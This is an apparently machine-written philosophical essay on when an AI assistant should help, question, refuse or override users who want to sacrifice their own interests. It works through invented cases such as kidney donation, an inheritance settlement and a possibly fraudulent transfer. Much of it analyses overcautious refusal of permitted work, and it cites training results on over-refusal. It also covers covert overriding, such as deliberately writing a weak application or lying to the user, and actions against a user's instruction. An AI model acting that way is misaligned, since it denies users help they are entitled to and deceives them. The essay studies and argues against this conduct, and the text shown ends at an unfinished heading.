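# When an AI assistant should honor a user's wish to sacrifice their own interests

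## The question, the cases and what an assistant can do

AI assistants are programs, built on large language models, that answer questions, draft documents and increasingly carry out tasks such as sending messages or moving money. Most people who use one want something for themselves, but some want help giving something up for another person, such as an organ, an inheritance or a career. The assistant and the company that trains it then need a policy on when to help, when to question the plan or refuse to take part, and whether the assistant may ever act against the user's choice for the user's own good. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, includes among its underexplored questions when a system may "constrain, redirect or resist" a user's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

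Philosophers have long debated the same issue between people, and between citizens and the state, under the name of paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, or replacing their judgment, for their own good. Their standard examples are ordinary risks, such as riding a motorcycle without a helmet to feel the wind. The rider gets both the pleasure and any injury, so a helmet law can at least be defended as correcting his poor judgment of the trade-off. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger isn't making that kind of trade-off. She already expects to be worse off than if she stayed at home, so an assistant that points this out tells her nothing new, and one that stops her also deprives a patient of a kidney they need. But there is also a reason for caution that the helmet case lacks. Hardly anyone else gains when a motorcyclist rides without a helmet, whereas a sacrifice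 usually benefits someone, who sometimes pressures the person to make it.

### The terms

People call almost any loss a sacrifice, but self-sacrifice in the narrower sense means knowingly choosing an option that is worse for oneself in order to benefit someone else, as when a woman gives her sister the only ticket out of a besieged city. According to Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, philosophers usually require that the act be voluntary and informed, and that some alternative would have been better for the person overall. These conditions exclude losses people suffer unknowingly, and cases where someone gives up a smaller good of their own for a larger one, like a student who skips parties to pass an exam. Heathwood adds that a man who gives to charity has not, strictly, sacrificed anything if guilt would have left him worse off for keeping the money, though he may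 still deserve praise for his generosity.

Helping others doesn't always require a sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* gives the example of a sick man who phones the theater so that somebody else can use his ticket. His motive is purely altruistic, but he gives up nothing. An act is supererogatory if it is morally good but goes beyond what duty requires. The same encyclopedia's *Supererogation* (2002) takes the standard example, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others, from the philosopher J. O. Urmson. Many sacrifices are supererogatory, but a parent who stays up all night with a sick baby sacrifices sleep and is only doing what parents should.

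Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. It differs from being good at something, since an actor may have great talent and be miserable on the stage. Autonomy is a person's standing to make their own decisions. A mother who keeps quiet about her adult son's private affairs, although she fears he will choose badly, respects his autonomy at some risk to his welfare.

In *Paternalism*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin defines an act or omission as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the person interfering believes it will promote the other's welfare, interests or values. Lying counts as interference, and so does withholding information that the person has a right to. An example from John Stuart Mill shows the difference between the two main kinds of paternalism. A man is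 about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. Soft paternalism allows interference only to find out or ensure that a choice is informed, competent and free, so a bystander may hold the man back until it is clear that he knows about the damage, but must let go if he still wants to cross. Hard paternalism allows interference, at least sometimes, even when the choice is informed, competent and free.

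Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects only the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, from strong paternalism, which also corrects the ends. In a sacrifice, the giver's end is someone else's good. Oddly, then, a weak paternalist would check whether the gift will help the recipient before considering how much the giver will lose.

Two further terms describe the state of the person choosing. Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a particular decision at a particular time. A patient waking from anesthesia may be able to choose lunch but not to sign away a house, and may be able to do both by evening. Voluntariness is the degree to which a choice is free of coercion, deceit and undue pressure. A man who lends his brother money because the brother threatens to keep him from his nephews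 acts less voluntarily than one who simply offers. Lawyers speak of undue influence when the pressure or abuse of trust is bad enough that a gift is not truly the giver's own. A familiar example is a carer who talks a dependent patient into rewriting a will.

### Five people

Five invented users make the question concrete.

Maya wants help applying to give a kidney to a stranger. Doctors call it living donation when someone gives an organ, or part of one, while alive, and unspecified donation when the donor does not know the recipient. Her case looks the most straightforward of the five because she can learn the medical risks in advance and the recipient has had no chance to pressure her. It is also the least reversible, because she cannot get the kidney back.

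Daniel has a legal right to half of a $400,000 estate. He tells his AI agent, an assistant with authority to act for him, to settle for $100,000, half of his share, so that his sister gets the remaining $300,000. The case is hard because the assistant would carry out the sacrifice itself, possibly without a lawyer or clerk looking at the offer before it goes out.

Ruth plans to leave a $60,000 job to care for her father. Besides her salary, she would lose pension contributions, and she may struggle to find similar work later. People will disagree about whether caring for him is her duty or goes beyond it. On Heathwood's reasoning, she may not be making a sacrifice at all. If staying at work would leave her so unhappy about her father that her life went worse overall, leaving is better for her.

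Elena wants to send her savings to someone she met online. If the person is real and in trouble, she may be knowingly doing something generous and expensive. If the person is a fraud, she fails the informed condition, and her loss is no more a self-sacrifice than having her purse stolen would be. An assistant receives the same request either way. Undue influence is an intermediate case, in which the friend exists and needs money but has used Elena's loneliness to get it.

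Tom says his family would be better off without him and asks for help giving his things away. Both the remark and the request are recognized warning signs of suicide. Mark Overvold, whom Heathwood quotes, imagined a father who ends his life so that his sons can go to college. Overvold's example stipulates that the father is right about every consequence and holds all of them clearly in mind. An assistant can't assume either about Tom, whose belief about his family may be a product of depression and is the first thing to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism reports an argument that people who know they are subject to depression would agree in advance to short-term intervention against suicide, to find out whether they are depressed and to try to treat it. Although Tom uses the language of sacrifice, he needs an assistant to attend to his safety before his belongings.

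### From helping to overriding

An assistant has more choices than yes and no. Daniel's instruction shows the range, running roughly from the least intrusive response to the most.

| Response | What the assistant does with Daniel's instruction |
|---|---|
| Help | Sends the $100,000 settlement offer |
| Inform | Tells him that his half is worth $200,000 and that a signed settlement may be hard to undo |
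| Ask | Asks whether his sister knows, and what he wants the money to do for her |
| Object | Says that it thinks the offer is a mistake, and sends it if he confirms |
| Delay | Holds the offer until the next morning and tells him so |
| Decline | Tells him it will not send the offer and that he can send it himself |
| Act against the instruction, or alert others | Offers to settle for $200,000 instead, or writes to his wife without his leave |

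Assistants already use several of the middle responses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies how conversations with language models can weaken people's control over their own decisions. It has separate categories for turning users back to their own values ("What matters most to you here?"), stating that the decision is theirs, and setting a boundary, such as declining to decide for them. An assistant can do any of these without judging whether Daniel is right.

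The order is only rough. Asking Maya the same question five times burdens her more than objecting frankly once. A night's delay does Ruth no harm if her resignation letter can go out on Tuesday as well as Monday, but Daniel can no longer decide for himself if his court deadline passes overnight. An assistant can also combine responses. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating assistants as fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put a client's interests first. Its proposal would let an assistant refuse certain egregious acts while still giving information that could plausibly harm the user, for instance about vaping.

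An assistant honors a choice when it gives the help the person asked for, even if it disagrees and says so. A travel agent who thinks a client's destination is dangerous can say so and still book the flight, and the client learns something she wouldn't have if the agent had stayed silent. Daniel's agent can likewise state its concern in two sentences and then help. It can also decline, which means refusing to help while leaving the person free to proceed by other means. Overriding differs from both because it prevents or reverses what the person has chosen.

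Two examples in Daniel Groll's *Paternalism and Rights* (2018) test that boundary. In the first, Fatima is losing her hearing from loud concerts, has ignored her doctors, and wants to go to another concert tonight. Her friend Rob hides her car keys to protect her hearing. He plainly overrides her choice, and he also interferes with her property. In the second, Fatima can get there only in Rob's car, which he knows she will take with or without permission, so he hides his own keys. He withholds only his own property, yet many people still find this paternalistic. Groll agrees. He argues that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, and that Rob infringes this right in both cases.

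Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, objects that Groll's right would make some ordinary kindnesses wrong. Amy buys her colleague Sam a birthday book purely to please him, and nobody thinks she owes him an apology. But she would wrong him if he had asked not to be given a book and she bought one anyway to improve him. Sheintul thinks the fault is "taking over" a matter that belongs to someone else, by interfering with their decision or ignoring it. This account fits assistants better than Groll's test of motive, because so much of what an assistant properly does is for the user's benefit. Sheintul still condemns Rob for hiding his own keys, because the choice about Fatima's hearing is hers.

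So declining to help can also be paternalistic. Whether it is depends partly on the reason. Sheintul notes that, on Groll's view, Rob would not have acted paternalistically if he had only wanted to save gas, and an assistant that declines Daniel's task because it cannot handle estate law is in a similar position. It also matters what other options the person has. Rob's car was the only way to the concert, so his refusal was closer to overriding Fatima's choice than his ownership of the car suggests. If an assistant will not write Maya's application, she can write it herself that afternoon. But if Daniel's agent refuses an hour before the deadline, when only the agent can file the papers, he has no alternative, just as Fatima had none.

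An assistant that declines also has to do so openly. If it writes Maya a deliberately weak application, or tells her falsely that hospitals do not accept strangers as donors, it has overridden her while appearing to help. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that when Anthropic's assistant refuses, it should do so as a "transparent conscientious objector". Alerting others is at the far end of the range, even when it doesn't physically stop anything, because it takes control of a private matter away from the user. That would be hard to defend in Daniel's case, but it may be the right thing to do for Tom if his life is in danger.

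There are three positions on how far along this range an assistant may go. Those who would defer to the user draw on two arguments that Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, finds in the liberal tradition: that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, and that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its results. Those who would protect the user from the loss reply that if one can keep people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. The middle position extends soft paternalism from the state to software, so the assistant helps once it has checked that the choice is informed, competent and free. Supporters of these positions disagree about whether a chosen sacrifice is a loss, a mistake or neither, and about how much an assistant should borrow from the way medicine screens living donors. They also disagree about whether an assistant can judge a user's capacity and the pressure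 on them from a conversation, and about what changes when the assistant's own action completes the gift, as it does in Daniel's case.

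## The case for deferring to the user

People who favor deferring to the user think an assistant should honor an informed, competent and free choice, however much the user stands to lose. They would let the assistant warn Daniel, question him and disagree with him, but not stop him or withhold its help because it thinks he should keep his money. Their arguments come from philosophers who wrote mostly about what the state may forbid, so the conclusions need some adjusting before they apply to a company's software.

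### Mill's two claims

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argues that society may compel its members only to prevent harm to other people. "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," he writes. He defends this with two claims, and a person could accept either without the other.

Mill argues that each of us cares more about our own life than almost anyone else does, and knows our own feelings and circumstances far better. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit the particular case. He concludes that when the public interferes in private conduct, it probably does so "wrongly, and in the wrong place". An AI assistant is in the same position as these outsiders. Suppose Daniel wants to sign over half his inheritance to his sister. Even if the assistant has learned that people who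 do this usually regret it, it won't know what she did for their parents unless he tells it.

This argument is weaker where the outsider knows more. An assistant may understand surgical risk better than Maya and pension rules better than Ruth, and its advantage will probably grow. If knowledge were the only reason to defer, a good enough assistant would be justified in overruling them. But it can explain such facts in a few sentences. Once Ruth has the pension figures, she mainly has to judge how much her father's last years matter to her, and she knows more about that than any assistant.

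Mill also claims that a person has the authority to decide about his own interests even when he is wrong. Others may offer him advice and exhortation, or press it on him unasked, but "he himself is the final judge". Mill thinks letting others constrain him for his own good is a far greater evil than any mistake he is likely to make after hearing their warnings. So an assistant may inform, ask and object, even bluntly.

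A sacrifice is meant to affect somebody else, so it doesn't fit neatly into the private sphere Mill wanted to protect. But he lets society intervene only when conduct affects others "prejudicially", and Daniel's sister gains from his offer and can turn it down. Mill also denies that he is preaching selfish indifference, and calls for "a great increase of disinterested exertion to promote the good of others".

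Mill's principle has a limit, however. He says a man whose extravagance leaves him unable to support his family deserves blame for failing them, and would deserve as much if he had put the money into a prudent investment. A generous gift is presumably no better an excuse. If Daniel can pay his child support only out of the inheritance, part of the $100,000 he is giving up isn't really his to give. An assistant that pointed this out would be acting for his children, so Mill's objection to paternalism wouldn't apply.

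### Sovereignty and consent

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg describes four views on what should happen when a person's right to choose conflicts with their own good. Some people deny that the two ever conflict, or think they do so too rarely to matter. Others give priority to the person's good, because they think the right exists only to serve it. Others weigh the two case by case. Feinberg himself gives priority to the right, because he thinks a person's life belongs to them and they must decide what to do with it, for better or worse.

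Feinberg models this right on the sovereignty of nations. In *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, a lecture that became much of the book's central chapter, Feinberg (1983) includes in each person's domain their body, privacy and property, and at least the vital decisions of their life, such as which career to enter. That domain covers Maya's kidney, Daniel's inheritance, Ruth's job and Elena's savings. Sovereignty in this sense is all or nothing. Even one foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes it, though less seriously than a squadron of jets over the capital. So if Daniel has told his agent to send the offer now, the agent can't justify holding it overnight by calling the intrusion small. Feinberg knew that some liberals would find this too strict when applied to seat belts. He advised them to draw the domain more narrowly, around the critical decisions of a life, and to keep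 its protection absolute. Most of the sacrifices that would worry an assistant would still fall within that narrower domain.

Feinberg also considers people who knowingly choose what is worse for them. He would doubt that a choice was voluntary if a man made it *because* it was bad for him, but a man may instead accept the harm for the sake of others or of a cause. Feinberg asks readers to imagine themselves in that position, and doubts that they would want anyone to stop them for their own good. Later regret doesn't prove that someone should have intervened, since a person who wishes he had kept his money may still be glad that nobody forced him to. Feinberg says an adult can have very good reasons for giving away everything he owns, even if others find the decision saintly, romantic or "just plain odd".

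These arguments concern the person who chooses, but an assistant is a second party. For second parties, Feinberg relies on an old legal maxim, *volenti non fit injuria*: a person is not wronged by what they consent to. He distinguishes two senses of harm. One is setting back someone's interests, and the other is setting them back wrongfully. A surgeon who removes Maya's kidney with her consent leaves her physically worse off but does not wrong her. The same is true of the agent that sends Daniel's offer. If a rule against harming users means harm in the wrongful sense, it gives neither the surgeon nor the agent a reason to stop.

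Feinberg uses moneylending to show how a rule can restrict someone it doesn't directly apply to. A borrower badly needs capital and is willing to pay 50 percent interest. A usury law penalizes only the lender, but it also prevents the borrower from getting the loan, for his own protection. Feinberg calls this indirect paternalism. Similarly, a company that trains its assistant never to help with large gifts doesn't forbid users from making them, but it restricts users through the assistant.

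Even some opponents respect this case. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Arneson credits Feinberg with the best arguments available against hard paternalism, though he concludes that they fail.

### The insult in substituted judgment

Feinberg compares paternalism to crossing a border. Seana Shiffrin, another philosopher of law, argued in 2000 that it is also insulting. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) builds on her account. Cholbi describes paternalists as trying to "take over or control" another person's agency because they think their own judgment is better, and Shiffrin calls this an "intrusion into and insult to" that agency. Paternalists need not think their judgment is better about everything. A woman may trust her friend's judgment about food and still think that she should manage his finances. An assistant that omits the transplant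 center's contact details, hoping Maya will lose interest, insults her in the same way.

Shiffrin's account of paternalism covers some cases that Dworkin's definition misses, because she doesn't require the person interfering to be aiming at the other's good. It is enough that the decision belongs to the other person. Suppose Daniel's agent stalls because it calculates that a charity would use the money better than his sister would. This is paternalism on Shiffrin's account, because Daniel decides who gets his money, but not on Dworkin's, because the agent isn't trying to benefit Daniel.

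Her objection also doesn't depend on the assistant being wrong. Cholbi argues that respect calls for deference even when someone really does exercise their judgment badly. This makes the argument more durable than Mill's claim about knowledge, which a well-informed assistant could undermine. Cholbi accepts that a large enough benefit might justify a paternalistic act, and he regards interfering with people's ends as generally more objectionable than interfering with their means. An agent that holds Daniel's offer because the form has the wrong case number interferes only with his means. If it holds the offer because it thinks he ought to want the money for himself, it interferes with his ends. Most objections to a sacrifice are of this second kind.

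### Why a sacrifice strengthens the case

The arguments so far support deferring to a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet as much as to a donor. Three further steps in the argument give the donor a stronger claim to deference.

A helmet law corrects a rider's misjudgment of his own good, but Maya isn't pursuing her own good. She may be wrong about how risky the surgery is or how long she will need off work, and an assistant should tell her if she is. Once she has those facts right, there is no error left to correct, whether or not a chosen sacrifice is really a loss.

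Overriding Daniel's wish also affects his sister. If his agent offers to settle for $200,000 instead of the $100,000 he wanted, and she accepts, she ends up $100,000 poorer than he intended. She had no right to that money, and Daniel would have done her no wrong by keeping it. But anyone who interferes for the sake of welfare has to explain why only one person's welfare counts. If Daniel is comfortable and his sister is about to lose her home, the money will very likely do more good in her hands. An assistant that counted both people's welfare would then send the $100,000 offer. Counting only Daniel's would put his interests ahead of hers when he has just chosen not to.

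Finally, suppose Daniel had asked the assistant for a letter holding out for $300,000, which is $100,000 more than his share. If it would have drafted that letter without comment but resists writing the generous one, it is treating self-interest as the only sane aim a person can have. Many users would meet the same attitude, and it would discourage the effort for others that Mill wanted more of.

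This step is the weakest of the three, because an assistant can have another reason for treating the two letters differently. The sister gains from the generous one and may have pushed Daniel into it. An assistant can ask whether he feels pressured without treating generosity as a symptom. The argument counts against refusing Daniel because of what he will lose, but the assistant can still ask how he decided.

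### One refusal, many users

Human advisers disagree, which protects their clients. Suppose each lawyer in a city independently turns away one in ten clients like Daniel. Only one such client in a hundred would be turned away by the first two lawyers they asked, and one in a thousand by the first three. Now suppose all these clients use the same assistant, and its training leads it to refuse requests like theirs. They would all lose that help at once, and asking again would mostly bring the same answer. Rival assistants reduce the problem only if their makers have trained them differently.

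In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) had a model generate its own training exercises from a specification, a document setting out how a model should behave and why. In the specification, they warn the model that because it "operates at scale", its errors can compound across conversations. Their concern there is with models that take dramatic action on their own initiative, but mistaken refusals multiply in the same way. Such refusals are also harder to notice, since a patient who dies waiting for a kidney will never learn that an assistant discouraged a donor.

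Scale magnifies mistaken help too. An assistant that sends Elena's savings without asking any questions will do the same for everyone else the swindler has approached. The argument therefore favors deference only where refusing is more likely to be a mistake than helping. That is plausible for a kidney offered to a hospital, where doctors will examine the donor anyway, but much less so for money wired to someone the user has never met.

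The specification also explicitly opposes paternalism. The model should be "substantively and non-paternalistically helpful" and should treat users as "intelligent adults capable of determining what is good for them". Zhang and colleagues' reason is that users, unlike the model, have to live with the consequences of decisions about their own lives. They add that withholding help on the assumption that someone can't handle it is "both disrespectful and usually mistaken", which combines Shiffrin's complaint with Mill's. If a request carries risks the user may have overlooked, the model should explain them and then respect the user's choice.

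Parts of this wording fit a sacrifice badly, because Maya isn't determining what is good for her and a stranger will also live with the consequences. The same principle says the model should respect choices on matters "that are legitimately theirs to decide", which fits her better. The principle may also conflict with the rest of the document, where helpfulness ranks below safety and ethics and the model should decline if helping would risk "drastic or irreversible harm". Losing a kidney is irreversible, so a model that read this literally might refuse to help Maya. The consent maxim points to a narrower reading, in which the clause covers only harm that people haven't agreed to bear.

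Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of leaving out the helpfulness principles, using AgentHarm, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that need the same tools. When they trained the model on the safety and ethics principles alone, its score on the harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. With the full document, that score was 76.7, while its score for carrying out harmful requests fell from 22.6 to 14.8. So a developer can make a model safer without making it less useful for ordinary work. This is only indirect support for deference, because the tasks didn't involve users sacrificing their own interests, and the full document added three helpfulness principles together, so one of the others may explain the result.

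### Must anyone help?

One objection is that consent permits others to act but doesn't oblige them to. If Maya agrees to surgery, a surgeon can operate without wronging her, but no surgeon has to. Feinberg accepts this, saying that a person has a right to an operation they have chosen if "the surgeon is willing". He makes a similar point about contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery. A state that refuses to enforce such a contract withholds a service without forbidding anything. Mill also allows people to avoid a man whose conduct they dislike. It seems to follow that an assistant, or the company behind it, may stay out of Daniel's affairs.

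An assistant may often refuse to help, but its reason matters. Shiffrin argued that a court that declines to enforce a grossly one-sided contract need not be acting paternalistically, because it may simply not want to take part in exploitation. An assistant can refuse to help a swindler write to Elena for the same reason. But an assistant that routinely drafts settlement letters and refuses only Daniel's, because he would lose by it, has no such reason. It has decided that he should keep the money and is using its refusal to bring that about.

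The objection shows that users have no general right to an assistant's help, but it does not refute the narrower claim that an assistant needs a reason beyond the user's own loss to refuse. Even an assistant with such a reason should refuse early, for the sake of users like Daniel who face a deadline. Zhang and colleagues compare the model to a surgeon, who should decline an operation she has doubts about rather than stop partway through.

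### Is it really the user's choice?

The other objection is that sovereignty belongs only to people in a condition to exercise it. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* notes that Mill himself made exceptions for children, the delirious and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect. Feinberg imagines a man who agrees to a dangerous proposal while drunk and badly informed. Others may stop the deal that night, but they have no grounds to stop it if he agrees again the next morning, sober and informed. An assistant can seldom be sure whether a user is clear-headed and well informed.

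Feinberg would defer to a choice only if it is voluntary. That makes him a soft paternalist, although he said soft paternalism was "really no kind of paternalism at all". He also describes a stricter position, hard anti-paternalism, whose supporters might refuse to interfere even to find out whether a choice is voluntary. An assistant built on that view would send Elena's money without checking whether her friend exists. Few people who value their independence would want that, because a victim of fraud doesn't get what she chose.

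The check in Feinberg's version can become an excuse to override someone's choice. A person who finds Maya's plan incredible may conclude from the plan alone that she isn't in her right mind. Feinberg rejects this inference because a responsible adult can make a choice that looks unreasonable to everyone else. English law likewise doesn't treat an unwise decision as proof of incapacity. Doubt about a person's state of mind has to rest on something besides the sacrifice. Tom shows warning signs of suicide, so Feinberg's view allows an assistant to put his safety first.

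## The case for protecting the user from the loss

People who would protect the user think a large enough loss can give an assistant a reason to resist, even when the user has asked for its help. Even if Arneson is right, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, that the principled objections to hard paternalism fail, defenders of protection still need a positive reason to interfere with a gift. They have looked for one in the mistakes people predictably make, the self-respect some givers lack, and the duties people may owe themselves.

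### Predictable mistakes

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the American philosopher Sarah Conly argues that governments should ban cigarettes, make people save more and limit how much they can borrow. She thinks we respect people's choices because we believe they are good at working out how to get what they want, and that psychology and behavioral economics have undermined this belief. People tend to stay with the default, even when changing it would be easy. They can know the odds of an injury without vividly imagining what living with it would be like. In a short article, *Why Paternalism Is Justified* (2013), Conly concludes that people should help one another decide well, by coercion if necessary.

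Conly imagines sitting next to a man who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. She would warn him, and if he didn't believe her she would pull his arm away. Elena is in a similar position if she is sending her savings to a swindler and dismisses every warning. Feinberg would also allow someone to intervene in both cases, because neither Elena nor the man knows what they are choosing. But Conly thinks many ordinary choices resemble the antifreeze case, including choices by people who have heard all the facts. A motorcyclist who can recite the accident figures may only "sort of know" how dangerous it is to ride without a helmet, and she sees no sharp line between sort of knowing and ignorance. If she is right, nobody can say exactly when Maya is informed enough that a soft paternalist should stop interfering. Conly would decide each case by weighing the benefits of interfering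 against the drawbacks.

Conly sets four conditions on coercion, and they would protect many gifts from interference. One is that the activity must defeat the person's own long-term ends, judged by the values that person actually has. Conly can't understand why anyone collects license plates, but she would let collectors spend their money on them. By the same reasoning, Maya may give up a kidney if saving a stranger is one of the things she most wants to do. Dworkin calls this weak paternalism, and it would apply to Daniel only if his gift got in the way of something he wanted more. For instance, he might be planning to retire at sixty and not have noticed that after the gift he could no longer afford to.

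The interference must also work. Conly points out that a ban on cupcakes would be foolish if people ate layer cake instead, and an agent that refuses Daniel's instruction achieves just as little if he emails the offer himself. The benefits must outweigh the drawbacks, including psychological ones, and blocking a gift has the further drawback that the recipient goes without it. Finally, the measure must be the most efficient one available. New York City spent a year asking restaurants to give up artificial trans fats, and the share using them stayed at about half. A ban then cut it to under 2 percent. Conly doesn't insist on trying gentler measures first, because people may prefer one firm rule to constant hectoring.

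Her conditions point to laws about a few kinds of large, irreversible gift. A legislature could impose a waiting period on big transfers to people the sender has never met, or stop people from giving away pension savings they will need to live on. These laws would override some users' wishes, but Conly's argument doesn't justify a company's assistant doing the same. She wants elected governments to intervene, so that individuals don't "roam the planet interfering with each other's lives". She reasons partly that everyone shares the same weaknesses, so no group has a claim to power over the rest. That reasoning would weaken if an AI system didn't share them, as it might not, but voters still couldn't remove the company behind it. Without a law, her argument gives an assistant good reason to warn users and, in a case as clear as the antifreeze, to decline to send the money.

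Conly reports that when people decide what to do, they worry more about regretting an action than about regretting a failure to act, but in the long run they regret inaction more. So someone who chooses to keep what they have, for example by backing out of donating a kidney, may also be making a predictable mistake.

### Giving from a lack of self-respect

A person can understand all the facts and still sacrifice their own interests for a troubling reason. The philosopher Thomas Hill explored this in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973). He felt there was something morally wrong with servile people, but he found it hard to see what right anyone had to complain if such people sacrificed only their own interests.

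One of his examples is the Deferential Wife. She wears the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see and moves to another city for his job, treating her own friendships as unimportant. She is happy and loves him, but she isn't making concessions in return for some of his. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she ranks them below his because she believes a wife's proper role is to serve.

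In *Self-Respect Reconsidered*, Hill explains that servile people fail to appreciate their equal basic rights. Some don't know they have them, and others know but value them too little. So how much someone gives up doesn't settle whether she is servile. A woman who knows she could refuse to move, but agrees because this job matters so much to her husband, may lose exactly what the Deferential Wife loses without being servile. Ruth might tell an assistant that she wants to be with her father while she can, or that her brother can't be expected to help because his career matters and hers doesn't. The second remark should prompt a question, even though her salary and her father's needs are the same in both cases.

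Jean Hampton, another American philosopher, challenged the assumption that selflessness is always admirable. *Selflessness and the Loss of Self* (1993) opens with Kierkegaard's remark that a person can lose himself quietly, though he would be sure to notice losing an arm or five dollars. Hampton argues that serving others deserves moral approval only if the person serving recognizes her own worth, attends to her legitimate needs and has chosen the service as a project of her own. If Ruth has stopped seeing a doctor because appointments take time away from her father, she doesn't meet the condition about her own needs, even if she freely chose to care for him.

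Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), looks at preferences that people form under deprivation. A woman in a poor household may eat last and say she needs less food than the men. Khader calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that didn't allow her to flourish, and likely to change in better conditions. But she doesn't conclude that the woman can't choose. The woman may have worked out, correctly, that the family will starve if her husband is too weak to work. Khader advises development workers to deliberate with the people they want to help and to improve those people's options, and she is wary of coercion.

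These arguments mostly support speaking up. An assistant can ask Ruth what she would do if her brother shared the work, tell her about family leave and respite care, and point out that she is entitled to say no. Blocking her resignation would be a poor remedy for servility, because it would again treat her judgment as unimportant. The case for declining is narrower. If a husband dictates a letter in which his wife gives up her half of the house, and she adds only that her wishes don't count, an assistant may refuse both because he is exploiting her and because of what she would lose.

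### What people may owe themselves

Hill's argument depends on the older idea that people have duties to themselves. According to Stark's *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself* (1997), Hill thinks that people who don't properly value their moral rights violate such a duty. Most people sometimes talk this way, as when they tell a friend that she owes it to herself to take a vacation. If they mean it literally, this is a problem for Feinberg's argument from consent, because Daniel might wrong himself by agreeing to a loss.

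Immanuel Kant is the best-known defender of duties to oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, he suggested in his lectures that they are about self-respect and have nothing to do with well-being. Other philosophers include a duty to look after one's own interests. Self-respect and self-interest can conflict, since a degrading job may be the best way out of poverty. Only a duty to look after his own interests would require Daniel to keep his money just because he would be better off with it.

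In 1959, the American philosopher Marcus Singer argued that duties to oneself are impossible. If Daniel owes his sister $5, she has a right to the money and can release him from the debt by giving up that right. If Daniel owed himself $5, he could release himself in the same way. But Singer says nobody can release himself from a duty, because a duty that a person can cancel at will doesn't bind him. Singer concludes that talk of owing things to oneself is only an emphatic way of saying that one has a right to do something and would be foolish not to.

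The most popular reply, which draws on Kant, distinguishes duties that others can enforce from duties to care about the right things for the right reasons. Daniel's sister can sue him for $5, but she can't make him pay out of love. Nor can she release him from a duty to care about other people, because they don't stop mattering when she says so. A duty to value oneself could be like that. This reply may defend the duty against Singer's objection, but it doesn't justify overriding a gift. Muñoz points out in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* that duties of this kind aren't supposed to be enforceable. An assistant could remind Daniel of his duty to himself, but refusing to send his offer wouldn't fulfill that duty for him.

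Muñoz accepts that people can release themselves from the duty but argues that it binds them until they do. Singer's objection resembles Thomas Hobbes's claim that a ruler who can repeal the laws at will is already free of them. In deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, this becomes ◊◊p → ◊p, which means that if it is permissible to make an act permissible, the act is already permissible. Muñoz gives a counterexample. He may ask his neighbor Carol for permission to ride her bike, but he may not ride it until she agrees.

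On this view, people owe it to themselves not to cause themselves significant harm, even for the good of others, but they can release themselves from this duty if they take the choice seriously and have reasonably good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this view to major decisions such as donating a kidney. Since another person's consent counts only if it is informed, voluntary and competent, consent to one's own sacrifice should meet the same standard. An assistant that sets out the risks for Maya and asks what she has considered would help her release herself properly. Muñoz's argument therefore supports informing and questioning her, but gives no reason to obstruct her afterwards.

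A duty to herself may not even give Maya a reason to hesitate. Muñoz concedes that a duty people can easily waive doesn't count against the harmful act, since they waive it by choosing to act. In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab objects with the example of Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece because his contemptuous brother has ridiculed it, and later blames himself. If Francis released himself from his duty simply by destroying the picture, he has nothing to blame himself for, yet his guilt seems appropriate. Schaab thinks a duty to one's present self can be waivable and still provide a reason to comply. An assistant that agreed could tell Francis, before he destroyed the painting, that his duty to himself gave him a reason not to.

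Muñoz also argues, in *From Rights to Prerogatives*, that rights against oneself explain why people may refuse to harm themselves even when the sacrifice would do more good overall. If Ruth's brother insists that she must give up her job, an assistant could use this argument to tell her that she may say no. But the argument protects people from sacrifices they don't want to make, and the users discussed here have decided to make one.

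Paul Schofield's *Duty to Self* (2021) goes much further toward overriding people's choices. Schofield argues that people see their actions from different perspectives at different times in their lives. Suppose a man enjoys smoking when he is young and falls ill decades later. From that later perspective, he could justifiably demand that his younger self not smoke. His younger self can't waive the demand because he doesn't yet have that perspective. According to Muñoz's review, Schofield concludes that the state may enforce such duties, for example by stopping people from smoking or restricting how much they borrow. Ruth at seventy-five, living on a reduced pension, might have a similar complaint against Ruth today.

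If this argument worked, it would justify some overriding, at least by the state. But it seems to rule out too much. Muñoz objects that if people can't consent on behalf of their later selves, they can't consent to an operation this afternoon. Even removing crooked wisdom teeth would wrong the person who wakes up sore, although it spares them worse pain later. Maya couldn't agree to donate a kidney, since every effect of the surgery falls on a later Maya. Muñoz accepts that if she changes her mind before the operation, her new decision cancels her earlier consent. An assistant can act on that point without overriding anyone by looking for ways to keep a sacrifice reversible. It might ask Ruth whether her employer would give her a year's leave before she resigns.

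### An assistant built for well-being

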